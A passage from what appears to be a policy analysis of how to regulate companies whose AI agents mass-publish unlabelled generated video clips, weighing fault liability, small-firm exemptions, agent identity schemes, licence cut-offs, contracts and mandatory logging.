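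Fault liability also has limits that better judging can't remove. The actress has to learn about the clip, identify the agency and pay for a lawsuit. The people who bought plasters may never discover they were deceived. If the agency's other 1,199 clips that day are unlabelled but otherwise harmless, perhaps nobody was harmed enough to sue. A court awarding damages afterwards also can't recreate a log that nobody kept.

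New duties could hurt small firms. Reed Smith's list of precautions includes a security audit of all systems that may interact with agents, a 30-day pause on new agents until the audit is complete, a register and a mechanism for detecting unauthorised agents. A ten-person agency would struggle with measures that a multinational can manage, and the cost might push the agency's clients towards the largest platforms.

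Still, headcount is a poor guide to how much harm an agency can do. Each of the agency's ten employees is responsible for 120 published clips a day. A fair exemption for small firms would depend on how much they publish and how many people see it, and would cover the tutor who runs two agents but not an agency that runs 300.

### Could existing devices close the gaps?

The identity gap is the easiest to close with tools that Chinese authorities already want to build. The May 2026 agent opinions propose digital identities for agents. On 4 November, 20 organisations led by a research institute under the industry ministry launched a self-regulatory convention at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), the group includes Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, and the convention's eight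 commitments cover verifying agents and linking agents from different firms, among other things.

The convention is voluntary and the marketing agency hasn't signed it, but large companies could make a verified identity a condition for using their platforms, as app stores did with filing numbers. In the US, Toh reports that a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction barring the AI company Perplexity's browser agent from password-protected Amazon accounts, and suggested that an agent may need the platform's permission as well as the user's. If platforms can require their own permission, a video platform could admit only agents whose record names a responsible company and carries a client code.

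California's licence procedure would be slower. It could take a week between A and B, and a similar rule would have to apply between B and the agency, adding another week. The agency would publish up to 16,800 more clips in those 14 days. The procedure also starts only when a supplier knows about the problem, and nobody can tell from a clip that has lost its marks which supplier to notify.

Cutting off access is more useful as a power for regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU authorities can, in some circumstances, ask service providers or other third parties to restrict access to an AI system's API. A regulator with this power that had traced several unlabelled clips to the agency could act without waiting for A or B to notice.

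Written agreements would cover the most companies at the lowest cost. The Chinese labelling measures already rely on one when a provider supplies a file without a visible label. A stronger version would require B's customers to record the client, agent and tools behind each published clip, and to put the same terms in their contracts with anyone they hire. Companies that send personal information to a model provider through an API already need a data processing agreement, according to Reed Smith, so most would only have to add clauses to an existing contract.

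Contracts are weak here because the actress isn't a party to them. The agency can promise B anything, and B has little reason to check whether a good customer keeps its promises. Regulators would have to require the records directly and be able to inspect them. Automatically logging one line whenever an agent posts a clip would be a modest burden even for an agency of ten people.

None of these measures would do much about an agency that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. It has no supplier that could end its access and no contract beyond a licence, and it can post through an employee's ordinary account without registering any agent. China could extend the marking duty to businesses that use their own systems to generate content for publication, as the EU does. Honest agencies would then add the marks, but catching dishonest ones would depend mainly on the video platform's detection,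 an informant or a complaint from someone like the actress.
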